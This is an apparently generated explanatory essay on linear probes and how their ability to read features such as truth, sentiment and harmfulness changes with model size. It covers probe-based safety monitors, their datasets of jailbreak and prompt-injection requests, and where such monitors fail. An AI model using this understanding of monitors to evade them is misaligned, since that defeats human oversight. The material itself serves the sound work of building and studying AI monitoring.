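# How scaling changes which features are linearly accessible in language models

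## Linear features, probes and model size

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. It does this by turning the text into long lists of numbers. A very simple classifier, called a linear probe, can often recover properties of the text from those numbers, such as its language, its mood, or whether a statement in it is true. A property is linearly accessible if a linear probe can detect it well above chance in texts not used to fit the probe. Which properties are linearly accessible, and how easily a probe can detect them, depends on the model, particularly its size.

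The subject has drawn attention because of its practical relevance to monitoring and training. Developers attach probes to deployed models to detect harmful requests and other problems, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls probes a standard tool for this. How well such a probe can work is limited by how readable its target feature is. In training, examples meant to teach a model one property often fit a second property equally well, and how easily each can be read may influence which one the model learns.

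### From text to activations

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector at layer ℓ is

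h(ℓ) = h(0) + the attention and MLP updates of layers 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the vector that the model looked up at the start. This running sum is the residual stream.

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input. They change with every text, whereas the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed once training ends. Most probe studies take their activations from the residual stream at one layer and one token. They often use the last token because, in most current models, information flows only forward through the text, so only the last position can draw on all of it. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probed Meta's Llama-2 models for the locations of places and the dates of events. The activation vectors in that family range from 4,096 numbers in the model with 7 billion parameters to 8,192 in the one with 70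 billion.

### A probe worked through

Suppose a film site wants a classifier that picks out positive reviews, and in the reviews it has collected, every positive one is long and every negative one is short. Sentiment and length are both features, meaning properties of the text that exist whether or not any model represents them. Length is a surface feature because a program could compute it from the characters alone. Sentiment is an abstract feature because it stays the same across many wordings and topics ("a triumph", "I would see it again tomorrow"). It is also the intended feature, the one the site wants its classifier to use. Which feature is intended depends on the classifier's purpose rather than on the text, so an editor who needed long reviews could start from the same collection and intend length.

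In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, positive sentiment adds (1, 0) to the activation and a long text adds (1, 1).

| Review | Activation (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, positive | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Short, positive | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Long, negative | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Short, negative | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. With weights 1 and −1, the total is x₁ − x₂, and a threshold of 0.5 sorts all four reviews by sentiment. With weights 0 and 1, the same threshold sorts them by length. Linear probes can therefore read both features perfectly from the same two numbers.

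To train a probe, a researcher records the model's activations for a set of labelled texts, fits the probe's weights with a standard procedure such as logistic regression, and tests the probe on texts that were held back. The language model does not change. The probe is small compared with the model. Wu and Wei's simplest probe for a model with 7 billion parameters has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation.

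The share of correct answers depends on the threshold, so many studies report AUROC instead. This is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe reads sentiment in the toy model from x₁ alone, the positive reviews score 2 and 1, and the negative ones score 1 and 0. The probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly and ties on the fourth, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Wu and Wei use 1 − AUROC, which they call probe error and which is 0.125 in this example.

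### The linear representation hypothesis

The toy model is built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this hypothesis into two claims that other work often treats as one. The storage claim is that each feature has its own direction, a representation vector a, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. The reading claim is that each feature also has a probe vector b, and multiplying b and the activation entry by entry, then adding up the products, gives the feature's value, at least approximately.

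The vector that stores a feature and the probe vector that reads it can differ. In the toy model, sentiment is stored along (1, 0), but the probe that reads it perfectly is (1, −1). Reading along (1, 0) gave only 0.875 because length also pushes the activation in that direction. The probe (1, −1) ignores length because its dot product with length's vector, (1, 1), is 1 − 1 = 0. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading is a more demanding claim than linear storage. The difference starts to matter in superposition, when a model stores more features than its vectors have numbers.

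The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is linear, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the exceptions, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear, has a lot of support and is correspondingly hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only once it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the test data.

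In a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A low probe score may mean only that the researcher defined the feature differently from how the model represents it. The same caution applies when comparing small and large models.

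### Present, readable, used

The Othello case also shows that information can be present in the activations without being linearly readable. A stone's colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so if the activations hold both facts, they hold the colour too. The stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is black. This rule is not a weighted sum of the two facts, so a linear probe cannot apply it. Showing that information is present is a weak result anyway, because the raw text already contains whatever the model could extract from it.

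The opposite risk is that a linear probe succeeds by assembling a feature out of simpler ones. To test whether a probe for latitude was merely adding up signals for "in France", "in Kenya" and so on, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes with whole countries left out. For the largest Llama-2 model, the average error on places in the missing countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random placement gives 0.5. The probe had evidently relied on country membership, but only in part.

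Whether the model uses a readable feature is a further matter. A layer can carry what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which no later layer consults. To test for use, researchers have to intervene. One method deletes the probe's direction w from the activation h, replacing h with

h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w,

and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this type on one-sentence film reviews. Removing a single sentiment direction cost the model 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying them. In that case sentiment was readable and the model was using it.

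Such tests are hard to interpret because deleting one feature's direction can change another feature. In the toy model, deleting the sentiment probe's direction (1, −1) from the short positive review turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The sentiment score falls to 0, as intended, but the length score rises from 0 to 0.5. A null result is also inconclusive, because the model may contain a second copy of the information elsewhere.

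### Training data that fit two rules

Language models learn most of their features during pre-training, which trains them to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. Unlike fitting a probe, this changes the model's own parameters.

If the film site fine-tunes a model on its reviews, two rules fit the data: call a review positive if the writer liked the film, or call it positive if it is long. Both rules label every training example correctly, so the examples don't favour either one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this underspecification. The rules give different labels only for short positive and long negative reviews, which the site never collected.

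Training still produces some rule, and the toy model suggests how. Its training set contains only the points (2, 1) and (0, 0). The usual fitting procedures draw the boundary midway between them, which gives weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5. A long negative review then scores 3 and is classified as positive, while a short positive one scores 2 and is classified as negative. The classifier has learned length instead of sentiment because length moves the activation further. If positive sentiment added (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the same procedure would have followed sentiment. Fine-tuning a whole network is messier, since the activations can also shift during training, and how well the toy model describes it is an empirical question.

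Experimenters study which rule a model learns by training it on ambiguous data and testing it on cases where the rules disagree. In an experiment much like the film-site example, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, showed two versions of GPT-3 sixteen film and restaurant reviews in which sentiment matched a rival feature, such as length or final punctuation. Both versions generally went by sentiment, but they were only prompted, so their parameters didn't change. Fine-tuning produced a less welcome result in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, where a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to tell Spanish code from English prose. Given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language, which would have been the wrong rule for a developer who wanted to detect code.

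Length in particular is a realistic rival. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second network that scores answers according to human preferences, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the answers people preferred. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on mathematics answers and found that length influenced all five. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes picked a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

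### What "scale" can mean

A model may be called larger because it has more parameters, was trained on more text, used more compute (the total arithmetic done in training, which grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens), or scores higher on standard tests of capability. These quantities tend to rise together but don't always, and readability need not follow all of them equally. Gurnee and Tegmark found places and dates much easier to read in Llama-2 than in Pythia, an older family, even though the largest Pythia they probed is about the size of the smallest Llama-2. They suspected the difference came from the training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

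Most probe studies that examine scale vary the number of parameters, largely because that is the easiest thing to vary. Developers publish families of models in several sizes with broadly similar training, such as the seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters that Wu and Wei used, and a researcher need only download them and record activations. Varying the training text usually means pre-training models from scratch. But within a family, the larger model has normally been trained with more compute as well, and its activation vectors are longer, which gives the probe more weights. A trend across sizes is therefore good evidence that readability changes along the family, but much weaker evidence that parameter count is the cause.

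For the film site, model size could affect whether sentiment is linearly readable, whether it is more readable than length, and whether a model fine-tuned on reviews where the two coincide acts on sentiment or on length. Sentiment counts as more readable if, for instance, its labels take fewer bits to transmit to someone who already has the activations (a lower minimum description length, or MDL). Sentiment can be readable without being more readable than length, and even when it is more readable, the model may still act on length. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied the amount of pre-training text and found that models trained on little text already represented grammatical features, but still followed surface features such as sentence length when the fine-tuning data allowed either.

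## Measuring how easily a feature can be extracted

Comparing how readable two features are, such as sentiment and length, requires a common scale. Probe accuracy alone has two defects as that scale. It can reflect what the probe memorized rather than what the activations encode, and it ignores how many labels the probe needed. Two probes that both reach 95% get the same score even if one was trained on fifty labelled reviews and the other on fifty thousand. Extractability is a broader concept that covers both the accuracy reached and the number of labels needed to reach it.

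### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun, verb and adjective. Many English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations can get most tags right by memorizing one tag per word, even if the activations contain no other information about grammar.

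A control task measures a probe's capacity to memorize. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. The tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, and the difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A multilayer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the perceptron could have got most of its score by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, and on the real tags by only 0.1 points. When selectivity is low, one cannot tell what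 the probe exploited, as Barez and colleagues explain, but the feature may still be present.

Comparing representations by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but those on the second were more selective, 31.4 points to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which would help its probe predict tags. Two models of different sizes could differ in the same way, and the one with more easily recovered word identities would then seem to represent grammar better.

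Control tasks also have a weakness, because their random labels depend on the word and activations encode word identity. This undermines the assumption that the labels cannot be in the activations and that only the probe can account for success on the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

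Selectivity is best understood as a check against a particular shortcut, so the control has to match that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning will recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

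### Counting the bits

Selectivity is still a poor measure of how many labels a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this by treating probing as a transmission problem. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. Without any prediction, a binary label takes 1 bit. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01.

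The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however. The online code solves this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block goes uncoded. Both parties then train the same probe on it and use that probe to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over every block after the first. A feature that a probe picks up from few labels starts saving bits early.

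Suppose the film site has 1,000 reviews in which length and sentiment vary independently. Each feature has two values, so its labels take 1,000 bits without compression. The online code might encode them as follows, using invented numbers.

| Labels sent | Labels already available for training | Bits for length | Bits for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 60 | 95 |
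| 201–500 | 200 | 90 | 240 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 50 | 300 |
| Total | | 300 | 735 |

In the last block a length label costs 0.1 bits and a sentiment label 0.6, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.93 and 0.66 on the correct answer. Both features are readable, but length is much cheaper. The relative extractability of sentiment is

MDL(length) / MDL(sentiment) = 300 / 735 ≈ 0.41.

A ratio below 1 means the cue is easier to extract than the intended feature. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used this ratio to predict which feature a model would follow after fine-tuning.

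Voita and Titov tested the online code on Hewitt and Liang's task. At ELMo's bottom layer, whose vectors don't depend on context, a perceptron probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The codelength was longer for the random tags, as it should be, at about 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings at that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but codelength was always shorter for the real tags. Codelength also separated trained from untrained models better. In a second set of tests, replacing ELMo's weights above the bottom layer with random ones lowered tagging accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but it raised the codelength from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

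An alternative, the variational code, transmits the probe's weights explicitly and includes them in the code length. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed. They may not always agree, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes gave much looser bounds. The online code is also easier to run, because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

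To compare features with different numbers of labels, researchers often use compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels uncoded divided by the number needed with online coding. In the example, compression is 3.3 for length and 1.4 for sentiment. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez et al., 2024) measured compression for gender and occupation in biographies, before and after training a language model to retrieve documents. It rose by 9–47% for gender and by 19–38% for occupation, depending on the random seed, so both features became easier to extract. Gender remained the more extractable feature, but the ratio of its compression to occupation's fell. A study of model size likewise has to distinguish whether each feature becomes easier to extract from whether the gap between features narrows.

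The ratio depends on the number of labels, even for the same model and features. If the example continued with 9,000 more reviews, at 0.1 bits per label for both features, the totals would be 1,200 and 1,635 bits and the ratio would rise from 0.41 to 0.73. Ratios are comparable across models only if the dataset and the blocks stay the same. A codelength can also exceed the length of the uncoded labels, because a probe trained on a small block may assign high probability to wrong labels in the next. In one of Lovering and colleagues' synthetic tests, 200,000 binary labels took about 398,000 bits. Their procedure also retrained the whole network instead of fitting a probe to fixed activations, so their ratio describes how easily a network learns each feature. This is close to what matters for fine-tuning but is not strictly a measure of linear accessibility.

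### Readability as inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others before it has seen the data. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that probing should measure how far a model's activations bias a learner towards the right answer on a task. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence,

p(y | H, P) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | H, P) df,

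where y stands for the labels, H for the activations, P for a type of probe together with a prior over its weights, and f for the probe's outputs. It is the probability of the observed labels averaged over everything the probe might have computed before training. A probe that is too simple scores low because none of its settings fit the labels. An overly flexible one scores low because it spreads its probability over too many possible labellings.

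The evidence is closely related to codelength. The probability of all the labels is the product of each label's probability given the labels before it, so

−log₂ p(y | H, P) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, H, P).

This is an online code with one label per block and a probe that averages over its possible weights rather than using one set. The main difference is how the probe is chosen. Immer and colleagues use whichever probe, from linear to two hidden layers, scores best on each set of activations, and then compare those best scores.

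Immer and colleagues tried this on 28 tasks. Random vectors never beat those of a trained model, so the method avoided a problem with accuracy-based probing. The best probe for word-level tasks usually had a hidden layer, and even linear probes overfitted without a penalty on their weights. They conclude that a linear probe should not be the default measure of how easy a feature is to extract.

They are right about ease in general, but linear accessibility is narrower. If a larger model only changed a feature's shape from curved to straight, a linear probe would show a large gain and a best-probe comparison a much smaller one. The linear probe's gain would matter to a developer who runs linear monitors, but it would not show that the larger model holds more information about the feature.

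### Logistic and mass-mean probes

Even among linear probes, the fitting method affects the direction found. Logistic regression gives an activation x the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

of being a positive example. It chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimize

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))],

usually with a penalty on large weights. Apart from the penalty and the base of the logarithm, this is the cost in bits of the training labels.

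The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed as an alternative, needs no optimization. Its direction is the difference between the class means,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. The score is θ·x.

The two methods find different directions in the toy model of film reviews. Its positive reviews sit at (2, 1) and (1, 0), with mean (1.5, 0.5), and its negative ones at (1, 1) and (0, 0), with mean (0.5, 0.5). The mass-mean direction is therefore (1, 0), the direction in which the toy model stores sentiment. Unpenalized logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin when the classes can be separated perfectly, which here gives the direction (1, −1). This direction is 45 degrees away from the stored one, so the logistic probe classifies the reviews better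 but recovers the stored direction less accurately.

Length causes this tilt because its vector overlaps with the sentiment vector, even though the two features are uncorrelated in the four reviews. If they were correlated, with three quarters of the positive reviews long but only a quarter of the negative ones, the class means would be (1.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25). The mass-mean direction would then become (1.5, 0.5), which leans towards length, while the logistic direction would stay at (1, −1) as long as all four kinds of review were present. If the two features coincided completely, as in the film site's own collection, both methods would give the direction (2, 1), which mixes the two features.

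Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected mass-mean probe for test data that resemble the training data. It replaces θ with C⁻¹θ, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. With the four original reviews and noise of variance 0.01 in each number, the corrected direction is about (51, −49), close to the logistic probe's direction. The corrected probe classifies well, and θ can still be used to estimate where the model stores the feature.

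### Comparing models of different size

Larger models have longer activation vectors, so a linear probe trained on them has more weights. A probe on the largest Llama-2 model has twice as many as one on the smallest. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can typically fit any labelling of those examples, including a random one. Testing on new examples reveals simple memorization, but the extra weights can still change how a probe behaves when there are few labelled examples.

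It helps here to train the same type of probe on more and more labels and plot its error against the label count. Wu and Wei use ten counts from 32 to 1,000,000. At 1,000,000, there are about 280 labels for each weight in their single-layer probe on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a shortage of data can hardly explain the differences that remain. Width may still help by giving a model more room to keep features from overlapping, but that would be a real improvement in readability rather than a flaw in the measurement.

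The best layer also varies between models, so probing a fixed layer could favour one size. Reporting the highest test score across all layers tends to overstate performance, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 32 would be about 2.1 standard errors too high and the best of 80 about 2.4, giving deeper models a small false advantage.

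Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates a probe's accuracy, so the layer should be chosen on separate data. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Character Information in Language Models*, probing 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Choosing the layer on the test data would have inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 and would not have tended to favour deeper models. This bias is small compared with a large trend, but it could produce a difference of a percentage point.

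Saturation, where a probe's score is already so high that it can't improve, is a more serious problem. On many publicly available safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, and Wu and Wei's probes come close to a perfect score with 32 labels. If a small model's probe for length is saturated and its probe for sentiment is not, only the sentiment score can rise, so a larger model will seem to favour the abstract feature even if both became easier to extract. Acharya and colleagues found an apparent trend with model size in the gap between what probes could read and what the models answered, but no robust trend remained once they accounted for saturated probes.

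Minimal pairs make a dataset harder by preventing a probe from using topic, length or style to predict the label. The two texts in a pair differ only in the words that decide the label, as when a true and a false statement about someone's military service differ only in the branch they name. A probe could still rely on those words alone, so in their harmful-request pairs Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side and used them on the other side in later pairs. Acharya and colleagues estimated the best score a predictor could reach from simple facts such as a word's length or its set of letters, and counted only accuracy above that score. The size of an improvement also depends on the scale used. Raising AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the probe error, as does raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first gain is only a fifth as large in AUROC.

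When a dataset is small, the labels run out before the probe stops improving. Comparing models at a single label count then mixes the error each probe would eventually reach with how quickly it gets there. A larger model may do better at 500 labels only because its probe learns faster. Plotting error against the number of labels separates the two effects, provided the curves extend far enough to level off.

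### Readable but unused

None of these corrections shows that a model acts on a feature. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested the link between probe scores and model output in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced each model's multilayer perceptrons with transcoders, networks that approximate a perceptron's output as a sum of a few active components. For each prompt, they traced which components contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's most likely next token, then switched off selected groups of components.

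In Gemma, switching off the components that mattered only to the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and the sentiment score from 28.3 to −12.1, and the most likely next token never changed in either case. The result for truthfulness was less clear-cut, as the score fell from 41.9 to 29.8 but the token changed in 25% of prompts. Switching off the components that mattered only to the token changed the token in 92–100% of prompts and barely changed the probe scores.

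The results of Palit and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that representing a concept and expressing it rely on separate machinery. The probe-only group consists of components that the trace had found unimportant for the next token, so its small effect on that token is partly due to how the group was chosen. By contrast, switching off the components that appeared in both traces reduced the truthfulness score to 2.9 and changed the token in 67% of prompts. For toxicity, the score fell to 36.5 and the token changed in 38%. A single next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a feature may influence a reply only several sentences later.

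Another experiment supports the objection. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender information from their retrieval models' vectors, the gender bias in the search results persisted. They attribute the bias to the queries or the document collection. The gender information in the vectors was highly extractable, but it was not causing the bias.

Other interventions show that models do use some readable features. For example, removing a sentiment direction eliminated most of a model's accuracy on film reviews. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to Llama-2's activations while the model judged false statements, and scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from a mass-mean probe scored 0.77 and the one from a logistic probe scored 0.13, although the two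 probes classified the statements about equally well. A weak effect may therefore mean that the fitting method missed the direction the model uses. A strong effect can also be misleading, since a mass-mean direction fitted to plausible and implausible text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70.

The apparent trend with model size even reverses depending on the fitting method. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the logistic direction scored 0.55 and the mass-mean direction 0.58. The larger model relies on the truth direction four times as strongly as the smaller one according to logistic probes, but somewhat less strongly according to mass-mean probes.

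## How probe error falls as models grow

The evidence on how well probes can read features is more consistent than the evidence on how models use them. Probes generally read a feature better from larger models, although for some features the improvement stops early. In an early example from 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 for places and dates. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that the predictions explain.

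| Dataset | R² at 7B | R² at 13B | R² at 70B | Unexplained share, 70B ÷ 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.75 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.68 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.82 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.77 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.54 |
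| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.58 |

R² rose with each increase in model size in all six datasets. The New York probe still left 64% of the variation unexplained, and that share had shrunk proportionally less than in any other dataset, even though R² rose by 0.14 for New York and only 0.03 for the world. Many of the New York entries are schools, churches and bridges that few texts mention, and a probe can't recover the position of a place the model never learned about. Three model sizes are too few to show what kind of curve the improvement follows.

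### Six datasets and two probes

Wu and Wei had enough models and labels to fit such a curve. They trained probes on six datasets of minimal pairs for each of 20 base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. Base models have been through pre-training but not the later training that makes a chatbot.

The truth dataset consists of short factual statements, such as what language a film was originally made in. The false versions use an answer that is true of something else. In the sycophancy dataset, a user asserts one of these statements and the assistant agrees, and the probe must detect agreement with a false claim. The policy dataset pairs the same content with a rule it breaks or a rule it doesn't. The general harm dataset matches harmful requests with similar harmless ones, for example printing twenty-pound notes at home and printing stage money. The jailbreak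 dataset surrounds such requests with text meant to make a model drop its restrictions, or writes them in a simple code. The prompt injection dataset places them in emails, web pages and other material an AI agent might read.

Wu and Wei split the truth data by relation, so a probe tested on who is married to whom was not trained on any statements about marriage. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by learning which answers are common. Two of the test relations still contain a spelling cue, so a small part of the truth score reflects spelling. On given names, a classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85, because "Gen'ichi" obviously matches Genichi Kawakami and "Angelo" does not.

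The simpler of the two probes is a logistic regression on one layer at the last token. The other, which Wu and Wei call CC++, uses every layer at every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest score. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, almost thirty times as many as the last-token probe.

### A power law in model size

With a million labels, the error of CC++ on truth fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. On a graph with logarithmic axes the seven sizes lie close to a straight line, which means that the error follows a power law,

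E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, here 0.147, and α sets how fast the error falls, here 0.216. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. Halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large. None of the seven models is more than 0.012 from the line.

CC++ reads more layers in larger models, which might have produced the trend by itself. To check this, Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models, each with equal numbers of layers but different sizes. Over the six tasks, the larger model's error was about 30% lower on average, as the power law predicts from the parameter counts. They could not separate the effect of parameter count from that of activation vector width in the same way. Width predicted the error of left-out models about as well as parameter count over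 all six tasks, and somewhat better on truth alone, so width may be the more relevant quantity.

The trend also doesn't seem to come from the models' representation of truth changing from nonlinear to linear. Replacing the linear probe with a perceptron of up to 256 hidden units changed the AUROC by an average of 0.004 or less across 13 models.

Part of the gain depends on which tokens and layers the probe uses. With a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 in the two largest. In a small model, much of what a probe can learn about truth is spread over other tokens and layers, but in a large one nearly all of it is in a single layer at the last token. The last-token probe's error therefore falls faster with size, by 18% per doubling compared with 14% for CC++. Most studies use only last-token probes, so some of what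 they measure as new information will be this concentration.

### How many labels the probe needs

The power law describes the error once labels are plentiful. With fewer labels, Wu and Wei treat E(N) as a floor that the error approaches from 0.5, the error of guessing:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

D is the number of labels, and B is the same for every model in the family, about 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. The fraction at the end is the share of the distance from 0.5 to the floor still remaining. For 10,000 labels, the formula gives the following.

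| Model | Floor E(N) | D√N | Share of distance left | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.171 | 7,000 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 7B | 0.095 | 27,600 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 72B | 0.058 | 85,300 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The smallest model's probe has a higher error floor, and with 10,000 labels it remains further above its floor than the larger models' probes do above theirs. The fraction of the distance to the floor that a probe covers depends on the number of labels D and model size N only through D√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same fraction. But extra labels can't lower the floor. The probe on the 7B model did not reach an error of 0.10 even with a million labels, while the probe on the 72B model needed about 2,900.

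A probe has covered half the distance when D√N equals B. Wu and Wei also estimated this half-way point separately for each model and found that it fell from about 8,200 labels for the smallest to 240 for the largest. This is surprising because CC++ has 21,504 weights on the smallest model and 655,360 on the largest, and a probe with more weights usually needs more examples. The most likely explanation is that truth accounts for more of the variation in a large model's activations. With few labels, the true and false examples also differ by chance in many other ways, and these differences skew the probe. Averaging them out takes thousands of examples if truth changes the activations only slightly, but a few hundred if it changes them a lot.

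The square root is a rough fit to the data and does not follow from any theory. From the smallest model to the largest, the formula implies a 12-fold drop in the half-way point, but the separate estimates drop 34-fold, with a rise from 975 labels for the 3B model to 2,132 for the 7B model. The formula also suggests that the 7B probe should reach an error of 0.15 with about 7,900 labels, but it took 16,000. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary by family, it ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5, with 0.47 as the best single value. The finding that larger models need fewer labels is much more secure than the exact rate.

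### Differences between families

Probe error on truth falls as models grow in all five families, but at quite different rates. The last two columns use the fitted curves to compare the families at 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Sizes probed | α | Error after each doubling | Floor at 8B | Half-way labels at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.405 | × 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.335 | × 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
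| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.174 | × 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.104 | × 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

Some of these slopes are uncertain. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, and a straight line fits any two points, so OLMo-3 can't be used to test the power law. Wu and Wei checked how much the range of sizes matters by refitting Qwen2.5 on subsets of models adjacent in size. The fitted α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 with two sizes and from 0.10 to 0.28 with three. It stabilised only with about four sizes spanning a tenfold range. The slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than such small subsets produce by chance, so at least those families probably do differ from Qwen2.5.

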